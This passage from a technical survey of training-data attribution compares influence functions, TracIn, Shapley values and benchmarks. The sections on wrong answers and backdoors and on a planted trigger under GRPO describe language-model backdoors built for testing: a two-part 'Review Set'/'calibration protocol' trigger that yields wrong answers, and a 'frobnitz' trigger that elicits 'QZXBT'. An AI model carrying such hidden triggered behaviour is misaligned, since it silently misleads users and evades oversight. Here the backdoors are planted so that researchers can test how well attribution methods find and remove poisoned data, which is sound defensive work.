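Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide up a prediction by following every training step. At each step, they average the prediction's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights, then multiply it by the change in the weights. This gives the exact change in the prediction, whereas TracIn's first-order version uses only the gradient at the start of the step. The change in the weights splits into a part for each example, including earlier examples that still act through the optimiser's running average, and a part for weight decay. The final prediction is therefore

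starting prediction + examples' shares + weight decay's share

In the run that starts at θ = 0 and uses 1, 2 and 6 in turn with step size ½, the shares are 0.5, 0.75 and 2.375. If weight decay also removes a tenth of the current θ at every step, these become 0.5, 0.75 and 2.4, and weight decay's share is −0.17. The four shares add up to 3.48, the final value of θ.

Eichin and colleagues checked the sums for a small convolutional network, a ResNet-9 and a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. When they averaged the gradient over 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification. With 10 points, the sums reproduced only 75% of the transformer's classifications.

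The transformer first memorised its training problems and only later learned to solve new ones, a pattern called grokking. The data's share and weight decay's share both grew from the start of memorisation and peaked near step 1,700. Weight decay then had the larger influence until the model solved all the test problems at step 1,939. Its effect was strongest in the input and output layers, which suggested that these layers were adjusting to a method the middle layers had already learned. To test this, the researchers copied the attention layer and the first linear layer into new networks with otherwise random weights. Those networks learned to solve unseen problems within 200 steps.

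They also applied the method to 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They simulated one training step from each checkpoint, and the shares reproduced the resulting change in loss almost exactly. Early in training, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers. After about 60,000 steps, the attention layers became more important, and weight decay on the output embeddings began to raise the loss instead of lowering it. They combined the examples in each batch to save computation, so these results describe parts of the model, not individual documents.

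On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, none of the methods predicted the effect of removing data and retraining well. The examples' shares did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, even though the shares add up exactly. The three-number run shows why a share can differ from the effect of removal. The number 1 moved θ by 0.5 when the model used it, but removing it lowers the final value by only 0.125, because the later steps make up most of the difference.

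### Shapley shares

Shapley values, which average each example's contribution over every order of adding the data, also add up to the total change from having no data to having all of it. The contributions in any single order add up to this change, so their averages do too.

Suppose the three-number model predicts 0 when it has no data. Adding the numbers in the order 1, 2, 6 takes the fitted mean from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 3, so the changes are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Over all six orders, the average change is −0.5 for the number 1, 0.25 for 2 and 3.25 for 6. The table compares these averages with the other scores. Its first column gives the effect of adding each number to the other two, without a penalty.

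| Number | Effect of adding it last | Representer value | Refitted representer value | Share over the training steps | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.375 | 3.25 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.625 | 3 |
| Fitted value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.625 | 3 |

The last four columns all pass the sum test, but they differ even in whether the number 1 raises or lowers the fitted value. The Shapley values also depend on the prediction for an empty dataset. If that prediction were 3 instead of 0, each value would be 1 lower and the values would add up to zero.

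Exact Shapley values require a trained model for every subset of the data, but within a single training step they are much easier to calculate. They also give an exact way to divide the change in a query's loss among the members of a batch, which the idealised form of TracIn lacks. Suppose θ is 0, the batch contains 1 and 6, the step size is 0.05, and the query has the value 2. The step lowers the query's loss by 0.335. The 1 alone would have lowered it by 0.050 and the 6 alone by 0.289, which together are slightly more than 0.335. Averaging each example's contribution over the two orders in which the examples can be added gives shares of 0.048 and 0.287, which add up to 0.335.

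For small steps, the effects within a batch are nearly additive, so each example's Shapley value is close to its first-order term. That term is the step size divided by the batch size, times the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* uses the same expression as its score for batches. Adding up these scores during training therefore gives approximate Shapley values for the whole run, without retraining. On MNIST, the sum of the scores over a batch had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step, for 100 random test images.

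These step-by-step values treat the weights at the start of each step as fixed, so they leave out an example's effect on later steps, which a Shapley value for the whole run would include.

### Examples that score high for every query

Scores can also be added up over queries instead of training examples. This often reveals a few training examples with high scores for almost every query. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites Barshan and colleagues (2020), who found that many of these examples were outliers or had the wrong label. It also cites other work that found that such examples tend to have a high loss.

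The length of the gradient explains this. Most scores are dot products, which depend on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. An example's gradient has the same length whatever the query is. With cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the labelled class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives the label. If p is 0.99 for a correctly labelled image and 0.05 for a mislabelled one, the second slope is 95 times as steep. If the gradients differ in length by the same factor, the mislabelled image gets the higher score even when the cosine of its angle with the query's gradient is only a twentieth as large.

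The same examples contribute heavily to total self-influence, because each example's self-influence grows with the square of its gradient's length. For the data 1, 2 and 6, the 6 accounts for half the total size of the influence scores on θ, but 64% of the total self-influence. A few unusual examples can therefore make up most of an estimate of the generalisation gap.

Barshan and colleagues proposed a correction called RelatIF, which divides an example's influence on the query by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. In one version, the divisor is proportional to the square root of the example's self-influence. Doubling the example's gradient doubles both the influence and the divisor, so the corrected score stays the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead divide each gradient by its length. They argue that ordinary scores are too low for examples that the model has learned to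 predict confidently, because those examples have small gradients by the end of training.

Both corrections change what the scores measure. In the three-number example, RelatIF assigns scores of equal size to 1, 2 and 6, although removing the 6 moves the fitted value three times as far as removing the 2. The original scores correctly show that the 6 matters most to the minimum of the objective. The 6 also has the largest influence on every query in this model, because all queries depend on the same weight.

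If an example scores high for every query, those scores can therefore accurately reflect the objective. They are less useful for explaining why the model gave a particular answer, since the same example would appear in the explanation of every other answer. In a deep network, only retraining can show whether the example matters that much.

Schoenegger and Roth tested how well small sets of training examples explain a language model's answers. They fine-tuned three models, with up to about a billion weights, on instructions, then scored 86,600 training examples for 1,000 queries. For each query, they measured how closely a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients could reproduce the query's gradient. Common ways of selecting examples, such as taking the highest-scoring ones, often did worse than random selection. Selections that also had to represent the other high-scoring examples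 did better.

The measure penalizes examples with large gradients, because the weights in the average must add up to 1. For example, a single selected gradient that points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long scores much worse than no explanation. However, the measure predicted whether one more training step on the selected examples would make the original answer more likely, which is evidence that it captures more than gradient length.

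## Tests in which the responsible examples are known in advance

Researchers can also test influence scores on data where they already know which examples are responsible. They add examples with a known effect to the training set, such as mislabeled photographs or documents that teach invented facts, and check whether these get the highest scores. Or they can use a model so simple that they can calculate each example's effect exactly, and compare the scores with those effects.

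The usual measure of how well a ranking finds planted examples is average precision. For each planted example, one computes the share of examples ranked at or above it that were planted, then averages these shares. If the only two planted examples are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the fraction of the dataset that was planted.

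A high average precision shows that a method can detect the planted examples. A method that scored every planted example 1 and every other example 0 would have perfect average precision, but its scores would be useless for ranking the ordinary examples or estimating the size of their effects. Planted examples also tend to be unusual, and a large gradient alone may be enough to identify them, as with mislabelled images.

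### Three choices behind every score

Li and colleagues define an influence score by which behaviour it measures (the target function), how the training example is changed, and what training follows the change. That training is a single gradient step for gradient similarity, a move to a nearby minimum for the influence function, and a new training run for leave-one-out retraining.

To see how much each choice matters, they fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 FashionMNIST images, with a small squared penalty. This objective has a single minimum, so they could calculate most of the effects exactly. They varied one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

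| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Query's loss and soft margin | 1.00 |
| Target | Query's loss and hard margin | 0.75 |
| Target | Query's loss and logit | 0.41 |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Training that follows | One step and five steps | 0.96 |
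| Training that follows | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.04 |

The logit is the model's raw output for the correct class. The hard margin is its lead over the strongest other class, and the soft margin is its lead over all the other classes combined. A τ of 0.41 means two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs, while 0.04 means they agree on 52%, close to chance.

The logit and the loss can rank training examples differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's logits for a photograph of a dog are 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fish, which gives a loss of 0.41. Training example A raises the dog logit by 0.5 and the cat logit by 1, while B raises only the dog logit, by 0.2. A has the larger effect on the dog logit, but it increases the loss to 0.52, while B reduces it to 0.35. The soft margin and the loss cannot differ in this way, because for a single query one always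 falls when the other rises. Li and colleagues prove that two targets related like this always give the same exact ranking, once the sign is adjusted.

The near-zero correlation in the last row comes from curvature. Suppose the target depends equally on two directions in the weights, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 0.01. Example A has a gradient of 1 along the first direction, and B has a gradient of 0.1 along the second. After one small step, A's effect is ten times B's. At the new minimum, each effect is the gradient divided by the curvature, or 1 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks above A.

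The inverse-Hessian ranking in that row was approximate because it used a damping constant of 0.01. Damping would halve B's effect and barely change A's, which brings the two rankings closer together, so it is unlikely to explain why they disagree.

Li and colleagues also measured approximation error, a separate problem, by keeping all three choices fixed and comparing an approximate score with the exact effect it was meant to estimate. For single steps, the straight-line approximation ranked examples less accurately as the step size grew from 0.01 to 1, except when the target was the logit, which in this model is a linear function of the weights. For re-optimisation, the inverse-Hessian score became less accurate as the example's extra weight grew from 0.00001 to 0.1. If the objective averages over the 20,000 pictures, the largest extra weight is like adding 2,000 copies of one picture.

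They repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network. The correlation between one step and the inverse Hessian was again close to zero, at 0.06. The correlation between removal and extra weight was also near zero, and the two gave opposite signs for the effect of around 90% of examples or more. A likely reason is the drift that also affects warm starts. If the network has not converged, further optimisation can change the loss in the same direction whether an example gains or loses weight.

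### Mislabelled photographs

Li and colleagues then used planted errors to test the choice of target in deeper networks. They gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, trained an 18-layer residual network, and ranked the photographs by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 others with verified labels. The table gives the average precision for three methods and three targets. Random ranking scored 0.20, and ranking by similarity between the network's internal representations scored 0.22.

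| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Influence function | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

No target was best for every method. Switching from the loss to the logit improved TracIn's results a great deal but made the influence function's worse. The switch reversed their ranking, because the influence function had done much better than TracIn when the target was the loss.

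Removing the top-ranked 10% of photographs and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit and by 1.1 points for TracIn with the loss. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Smaller removals gave less reliable results. Of the 450 photographs that gradient similarity ranked highest with the logit, 99.5% had wrong labels, but removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Removing 450 random photographs lowered it by 2.6 points, more than removing ten times as many did. Differences between training runs probably explain much of this, so accuracy after a small removal is a poor measure of how well a method detects wrong labels.

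### Wrong answers and backdoors in language models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on school science questions. Each training response contained an explanation followed by the letter of the answer. Of the 5,000 examples, 500 had a wrong letter after a correct explanation and another 500 had a correct letter after an explanation of something else.

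The best target depended on the type of error. For wrong letters, average precision was between 0.64 and 0.94 with the answer's logit or margin as the target, but only 0.11 to 0.13 with the explanation's loss. For misplaced explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the explanation's loss and 0.24 with the answer's margin.

They also planted a backdoor, a hidden condition under which a model misbehaves. In 500 examples, the question belonged to a "Review Set", a note mentioned a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and had the correct answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that met both conditions. It answered about 94% correctly when either condition was missing.

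The table gives the average precision for finding the 500 poisoned examples in three models. The response loss is the average loss over every token of the explanation and the answer.

| Method | Target | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Response loss | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gradient similarity | Answer margin | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gradient similarity | Answer logit | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
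| TracIn | Response loss | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| TracIn | Answer margin | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | Answer logit | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Representation similarity | None | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Random | None | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Gradient similarity did about as well as random ranking when the target was the response loss. The backdoor changes only the final letter, so most of the tokens in that loss are unrelated to it. The answer's logit and margin measure the letter directly.

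The training loss is therefore not always the right measure of the behaviour one wants to explain. Choosing a different measure as the target does not conflict with the training objective, which determines only the other parts of the influence function.

Choosing a good target also requires knowing what to look for. TracIn with the answer's logit scored 0.87 when the query contained the trigger and the target was the planted wrong answer. The score fell to 0.31 when the researchers left out the trigger, and to 0.06 when they kept the trigger but used the correct answer as the target. An investigator who had not yet seen the backdoor at work would have had little chance of finding its source this way.

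The researchers then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen3-8B. When TracIn ranked examples by their influence on the answer's margin, the top 500 included 75% of the poisoned examples, and removing them cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%, as low as after removing all the poisoned examples. When gradient similarity was computed with the answer's logit, the top 500 included 22% of the poisoned examples, and removing them left the success rate at 80%. The poisoned examples are largely redundant, so removing a few has almost no effect, and a backdoor that survives removal is weak evidence that a method picked the wrong examples.

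### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, planted facts instead of errors. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on documents that teach invented facts. Because the facts are invented, the documents that teach each one are the model's only source for it.

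In one task, the model learns functions that each return a fixed value. The researchers added the function names and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries use wording that is absent from the documents and request a function's output for an input that its documents never include. In the other task, the model learns to sort objects into two queues by a single property. For example, one rule sends luggage with a red strap to a queue named Birch and all other luggage to one named Cedar.

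Yu and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the number of facts, using from 1 to 50 documents per fact, and adding distractors to the function task. A distractor copies the wording of a query and ends in the right answer, but describes a different function. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N highest-scoring documents.

With 50 facts, TRAK's recall on the function task fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50 documents per fact. The recall of EK-FAC, the influence function with an approximate Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors lowered EK-FAC's average recall from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's to almost zero. The number of facts usually mattered less, but with ten documents per fact, doubling it from 50 to 100 lowered EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22.

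The effect of redundancy is hard to judge from these figures. Training lasted about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents, so without distractors the model was trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document and 4 times when each fact had 50. Recall also counts all 50 documents as responsible, even though a low score for one redundant document can correctly estimate the effect of removing only that document.

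BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query, had an average recall of at least 0.96 on every task. The function's name appears in both the query and the right documents, so matching words is enough to find them. BM25 uses neither the model nor its training objective, so high recall on this benchmark is no evidence that a method reflects either.

### Evidence in a few tokens

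Yu and colleagues split each document's score into one part per token to find out why the gradient methods failed. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, mainly those that state the answer. The usual score averages over the whole document, which obscures this evidence because there are many other tokens.

The usual loss makes the problem worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues instead used the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

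∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p)·∇(negative log-odds)

With cross-entropy, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of labels that the model predicts confidently, so a token it has learned well contributes almost nothing to the score, even if that token is the evidence for the fact.

The change matters only for the training documents. For a query with a one-token answer, the factor 1 − p is the same for every document being scored, so switching between the two losses does not affect the ranking. The loss and the soft margin agreed in the FashionMNIST experiment for the same reason. Within a training document, however, the factor differs from token to token.

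Yu and colleagues also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores instead of the scores for all tokens. On the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 in one trained model. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The table shows recall before and after both changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

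| Method | Functions | Functions, both changes | With distractors | With distractors, both changes | Routing rules | Routing rules, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| TracIn, compressed gradients | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

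The influence method TrackStar rescales every document's gradient to the same magnitude. Yu and colleagues suspect that this favours the very short distractors, but they did not test this. The two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all three settings.

Document length partly explains why distractors lower recall. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so one strong token counts about 20 times as much in the distractor's average. For gradient similarity with log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85, even without selecting the top tokens.

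### Log-odds scores and retraining

The factor 1 − p belongs in the influence function because the model was trained with cross-entropy. Without it, the formula describes removing a loss that was never part of the objective. Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy for the Hessian and changed only the document's gradient, so the new score is no longer the derivative of either objective's minimum. The change that improved detection could therefore also have made predictions about retraining worse.

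They checked this on FTRACE-TREX, an older dataset of facts from encyclopedia text, which labels the examples that state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts, then fine-tuned the original model again with eight seeds. The table gives the share of the labeled examples that each removal included and the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with retraining on all the data.

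| Examples removed | Share of labelled evidence removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |
| Gradient similarity, standard | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient similarity, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| All labelled evidence | 100% | 9 | 1 |

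Using log-odds made all three methods better at finding data that mattered to the retrained model. Selecting the top ten tokens made little further difference here. Log-odds probably helped because retraining starts before the model has learned the fact, when the answer token still has a large gradient. The standard score uses the gradient at the end of training, after it has nearly vanished. The PBRF has the same limitation.

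Removing every labelled example caused a drop of only 9 points, less than a quarter of the drop from removing TRAK's log-odds selection. The labels therefore identify text that states a fact, but the model's answer depends mostly on other data. The model learns a general pattern of answers from some of that data, which is why it also did worse on related facts. A method that is bad at finding the labelled text can still be good at finding influential data.

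### Comparison with simple baselines

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity between internal representations found them with an average precision of 0.99. LESS, which compares the directions of gradients after adjusting them for the optimiser, scored 0.63. Adding safe refusals to similar requests lowered these scores to 0.59 and 0.37, while the score of Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had relied largely on style and topic, which the refusals shared with the unsafe conversations.

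LESS nevertheless did better after retraining. For each method, the researchers took the data without refusals, removed the 30 examples ranked as most unsafe, and retrained three models. On all three sets of unsafe requests, each model gave fully unsafe answers less often with LESS's selection removed than with the selections of representation similarity, Wildguard or one other detector removed.

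The size of the advantage is uncertain. On one set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave fully unsafe answers 41% of the time after training on all the data, 32% after training on only the harmless data and 23% after training without LESS's 30 examples. Removing some of the unsafe data should not help more than removing all of it. The percentages are averages over repeated answers, not repeated training runs, so differences between runs may explain this result.

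Simple baselines can also do well on a test because it rewards matching words. On FTRACE-TREX with Llama-3.1-8B, *DATE-LM* reports that BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples among its top 50, while LESS found 4%. Yet the model was less accurate when the researchers removed LESS's top ten examples and retrained it than when they did the same with BM25's. It still gave the right answer 29% of the time for LESS and 39% for BM25. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' result on the same dataset.

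To make word matching less useful, the researchers planted false facts by consistently swapping names, such as Google for Microsoft, in half of the training examples about an entity. On Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity between gradients and similarity between representations both had a recall of 0.63. Despite this equal recall, removing the top ten examples per entity and retraining had different effects. The retrained model repeated the false facts in 1% of cases when the examples were selected using gradients and in 20% when they were selected using representations.

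*From Behavior to Provenance* gives a similar result for models that learn from synthetic tables. The researchers built a shortcut, or misleading clue, into some of the training tasks. TracIn was better at recognising these tasks, which were 1.81 times as common in its top 5% as in the whole dataset, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But the influence function was better at picking the ones that most affected the model's score. Removing the shortcut tasks that the influence function ranked highest lowered the score by 0.030 more than removing random shortcut tasks did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn.

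## Objectives that tie examples together and training on the model's own outputs

The standard derivation of the influence function changes the weight of one term in the training objective, so it needs a separate term for every example. Some common objectives, called non-decomposable losses, lack such terms because they compare examples with one another, so removing one example changes the terms that belong to others. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training data, so any change to the model changes the data.

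### A contrastive batch of three

Contrastive learning teaches a model to match related items, such as photographs and their captions. The model computes a similarity between every caption and every photograph in a batch. If s(k, j) is the similarity between caption k and photograph j, the loss for caption k is

−log( exp s(k, k) / Σⱼ exp s(k, j) )

This term is low when the caption is much closer to its own photograph than to the others. Each photograph has a similar term that compares it with all the captions.

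Suppose a batch contains three photograph-caption pairs with invented similarity scores. Each caption has a similarity of 2 to its own photograph. Pairs 1 and 3 show similar scenes, so each of their captions has a similarity of 1 to the other pair's photograph. All other similarities are 0.

| Term | Loss with all three pairs | Loss without pair 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Caption 2 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
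| Caption 3 | 0.41 | – |

Removing pair 3 lowers the total loss by 0.80, but caption 3's own term accounts for only 0.41 of this. The rest comes from captions 1 and 2, which are now compared with one fewer wrong photograph. The gradients also change, with the pull of caption 1 towards its own photograph falling from 0.33 to 0.12. Deleting only pair 3's own terms would leave its photograph as a wrong answer for the other captions. The loss due to pair 3 also depends on which pairs share its batch.

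*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) treats a pair's roles as right answer and wrong answer separately. The usual method works for the first role, because the pair has its own terms in the loss. As a wrong answer, the pair appears only in the denominators of other pairs' terms. The paper's method multiplies the pair's part of each denominator by a factor that is 1 in the original loss and 0 after removal, then uses a straight line to approximate how the loss changes with this factor. For caption 1, it estimates that the loss falls by 0.24, the probability the model gives photograph 3. The actual fall is 0.28.

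### Rankings, survival times and networks

Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, describe the same difficulty in other fields. Search engines can learn from ranked lists with a loss that has one term for each ranked position, which compares the correct item with every item not yet placed. If the correct order for a query is A, B, C and item D is irrelevant, A appears only in the first term, while D appears in all three.

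Cox regression, a widely used model of survival times, compares each patient who dies with the patients still under observation at that time. Someone who survives for ten years therefore appears in the loss term of every patient who died earlier. Some methods for learning from graphs generate their training examples from random walks between nodes, so removing a node changes both the set of examples and the loss on them.

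### The Versatile Influence Function

The Versatile Influence Function (VIF) uses a list b to mark each example as present (1) or absent (0). J(θ, b) is the objective that training would minimise if only the examples marked 1 existed. VIF can therefore define the removal of an example without a separate loss term for it, as long as the loss can be computed on a smaller dataset.

The usual derivation would now differentiate with respect to one entry of b, but J has no meaning when an example is 0.9 present. Deng and colleagues instead start from a more general definition in robust statistics, which treats the dataset as a probability distribution and shifts it slightly. For ordinary losses, they prove that the resulting slope is exactly proportional to a difference between two gradients, one on the full dataset and one on the dataset without the example. Other losses have such a difference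 too, so VIF uses it to predict the change in the weights:

H⁻¹[∇J(θ̂, all examples) − ∇J(θ̂, all but example i)]

The method computes both gradients at the trained weights, so it needs no retraining. At a minimum of the old objective, the first gradient is zero, and the formula gives a single step towards the new minimum, using the old objective's curvature. Multiplying this step by the target's gradient gives the influence score.

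For example, let θ estimate the typical gap between two numbers in the data, with loss ½(θ − gap)² summed over all pairs. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 have gaps of 1, 4 and 5, so θ̂ is 3.33.

| Number removed | Gap that remains | VIF's prediction for θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +0.22 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.56 | +1.67 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.78 | −2.33 |

Each prediction is a third of the true change because each removal takes away two of the three terms and two thirds of the curvature. With N numbers, the share removed is 2/N, so the error becomes small in a large dataset. The predictions add up to zero here because their sum counts every pair twice, and the gradients of the pairs cancel at the minimum. In a contrastive batch, removing one pair changes the other terms without deleting them, so the predictions need not add up to zero.

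Deng and colleagues compared VIF with leave-one-out retraining on three tasks. They ran the retraining twice with different seeds, which shows how high a correlation VIF could be expected to reach.

| Task | Dataset | VIF and retraining | Two sets of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Cox regression | SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Node embedding | Karate club network | 0.407 | 0.419 |
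| Ranking | Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 |
| Ranking | Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 |

On the SUPPORT data, VIF took 12 seconds, while retraining took 225 minutes. An exact influence function for Cox regression has existed since 1985, and Deng and colleagues prove that the difference between VIF and this exact function shrinks as 1/N.

These results are strongest for Cox regression, where the objective is convex. The ranking models were linear and also had a convex objective, but VIF agreed with retraining clearly less than repeated retraining runs agreed with each other. Only the karate club experiment used a non-convex model. Its two sets of retraining barely agreed with each other because each used new random walks, so a correlation of 0.407 is little evidence of VIF's accuracy in deep networks.

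### Changing one edge in a graph network

A graph neural network computes its output for each node from the node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Removing one edge can therefore change the loss terms of many nodes. It can also change the trained model's outputs even if the weights stay fixed, because information no longer passes along that edge.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, add an edge edit's direct effect on the outputs to its effect through the changed weights. They estimate the change in the weights by adapting the PBRF so that the model moves towards a lower loss on the edited graph and a higher loss on the original one. Earlier methods left out the direct effect, which in the experiments was about as large as the effect of the changed weights and only weakly correlated with it.

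The new scores had correlations of up to 0.95 with the effects given by the PBRF. An older method, GIF, was checked against retraining on the edited graph and reached only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the targets. Retraining is a harder test for a non-convex network, so the correlations are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare the accuracy of networks trained after each method has chosen which edges to change. On Cora, a graph of research papers, accuracy was 81.0% with the original edges, 80.9% with GIF's changes and 82.1% with the new method's.

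### How PPO and GRPO score a model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, and a checker or another model gives each answer a reward. Training makes answers with higher rewards than expected more likely and the others less likely. The training objective is the average reward the model would get on its prompts, often minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

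Training uses the model's outputs only to estimate the gradient of this objective, and no individual output appears in the objective itself. Removing one output, unlike removing a prompt, therefore leaves the objective unchanged. It changes only the path that a run takes, so an output's influence is a property of the run.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. If the critic predicts 0.6 for an answer that receives a reward of 1, the answer's advantage is 0.4, and training makes the answer more likely. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can change the model's probabilities. Once the critic has made its predictions, each output has its own term in the loss, but those predictions depend on the other outputs the critic learned from.

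Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt instead of using a critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1.

| Group | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
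|---|---|---|
| One correct, three wrong | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong answer removed | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Correct answer removed | – | 0 |

Removing a wrong answer changes the advantage of every other output. Removing the correct answer leaves three outputs with the same reward, so the group no longer affects the model.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a kind of average over pairs. Write rᵢ for the reward of output i and gᵢ for the gradient of its log-probability. Before the division by the standard deviation, a group of m outputs contributes

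(1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

The natural unit for attribution is a pair, as it is with the gaps between numbers. An attribution method that gives each output its own gradient holds the group's mean and standard deviation fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the output, which can change both.

A GRPO loss can also serve as the target function. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, supports this for behaviours that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a loss. The user samples several outputs, has a language model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour, and uses the ratings as rewards.

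### A planted trigger under GRPO

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution under GRPO by planting a behaviour in a model, and releases the test as BehaviorTrace. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, had to learn to write the nonsense word QZXBT when a prompt contained the nonsense word frobnitz. After a warm-up on ten supervised examples, the model trained for 1,000 GRPO steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the outputs received a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the outputs that received the bonus.

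Earlier runs had shown that such outputs cause the behaviour. In a similar set-up, with the bonus available throughout training, retraining without the boosted outputs reduced the behaviour's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other outputs, chosen at random, made no difference.

The table gives the share of each method's top k outputs that had received the bonus, where k is the total number of outputs that received it. One control ranked outputs only by gradient size, without using the behaviour.

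| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All the methods did four to five times as well as chance, but so did the control, which had the highest score on two of the three seeds. In GRPO, a group whose outputs all earn the same reward contributes no gradient, and the bonus created reward differences in groups that had none. A large gradient therefore indicated that the bonus had affected that step, whatever the gradient's direction.

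The methods had identified the steps that trained the model. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, no method differed from chance by more than about 0.03. This test could hardly have shown a large difference, because all the outputs in a step shared one gradient. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

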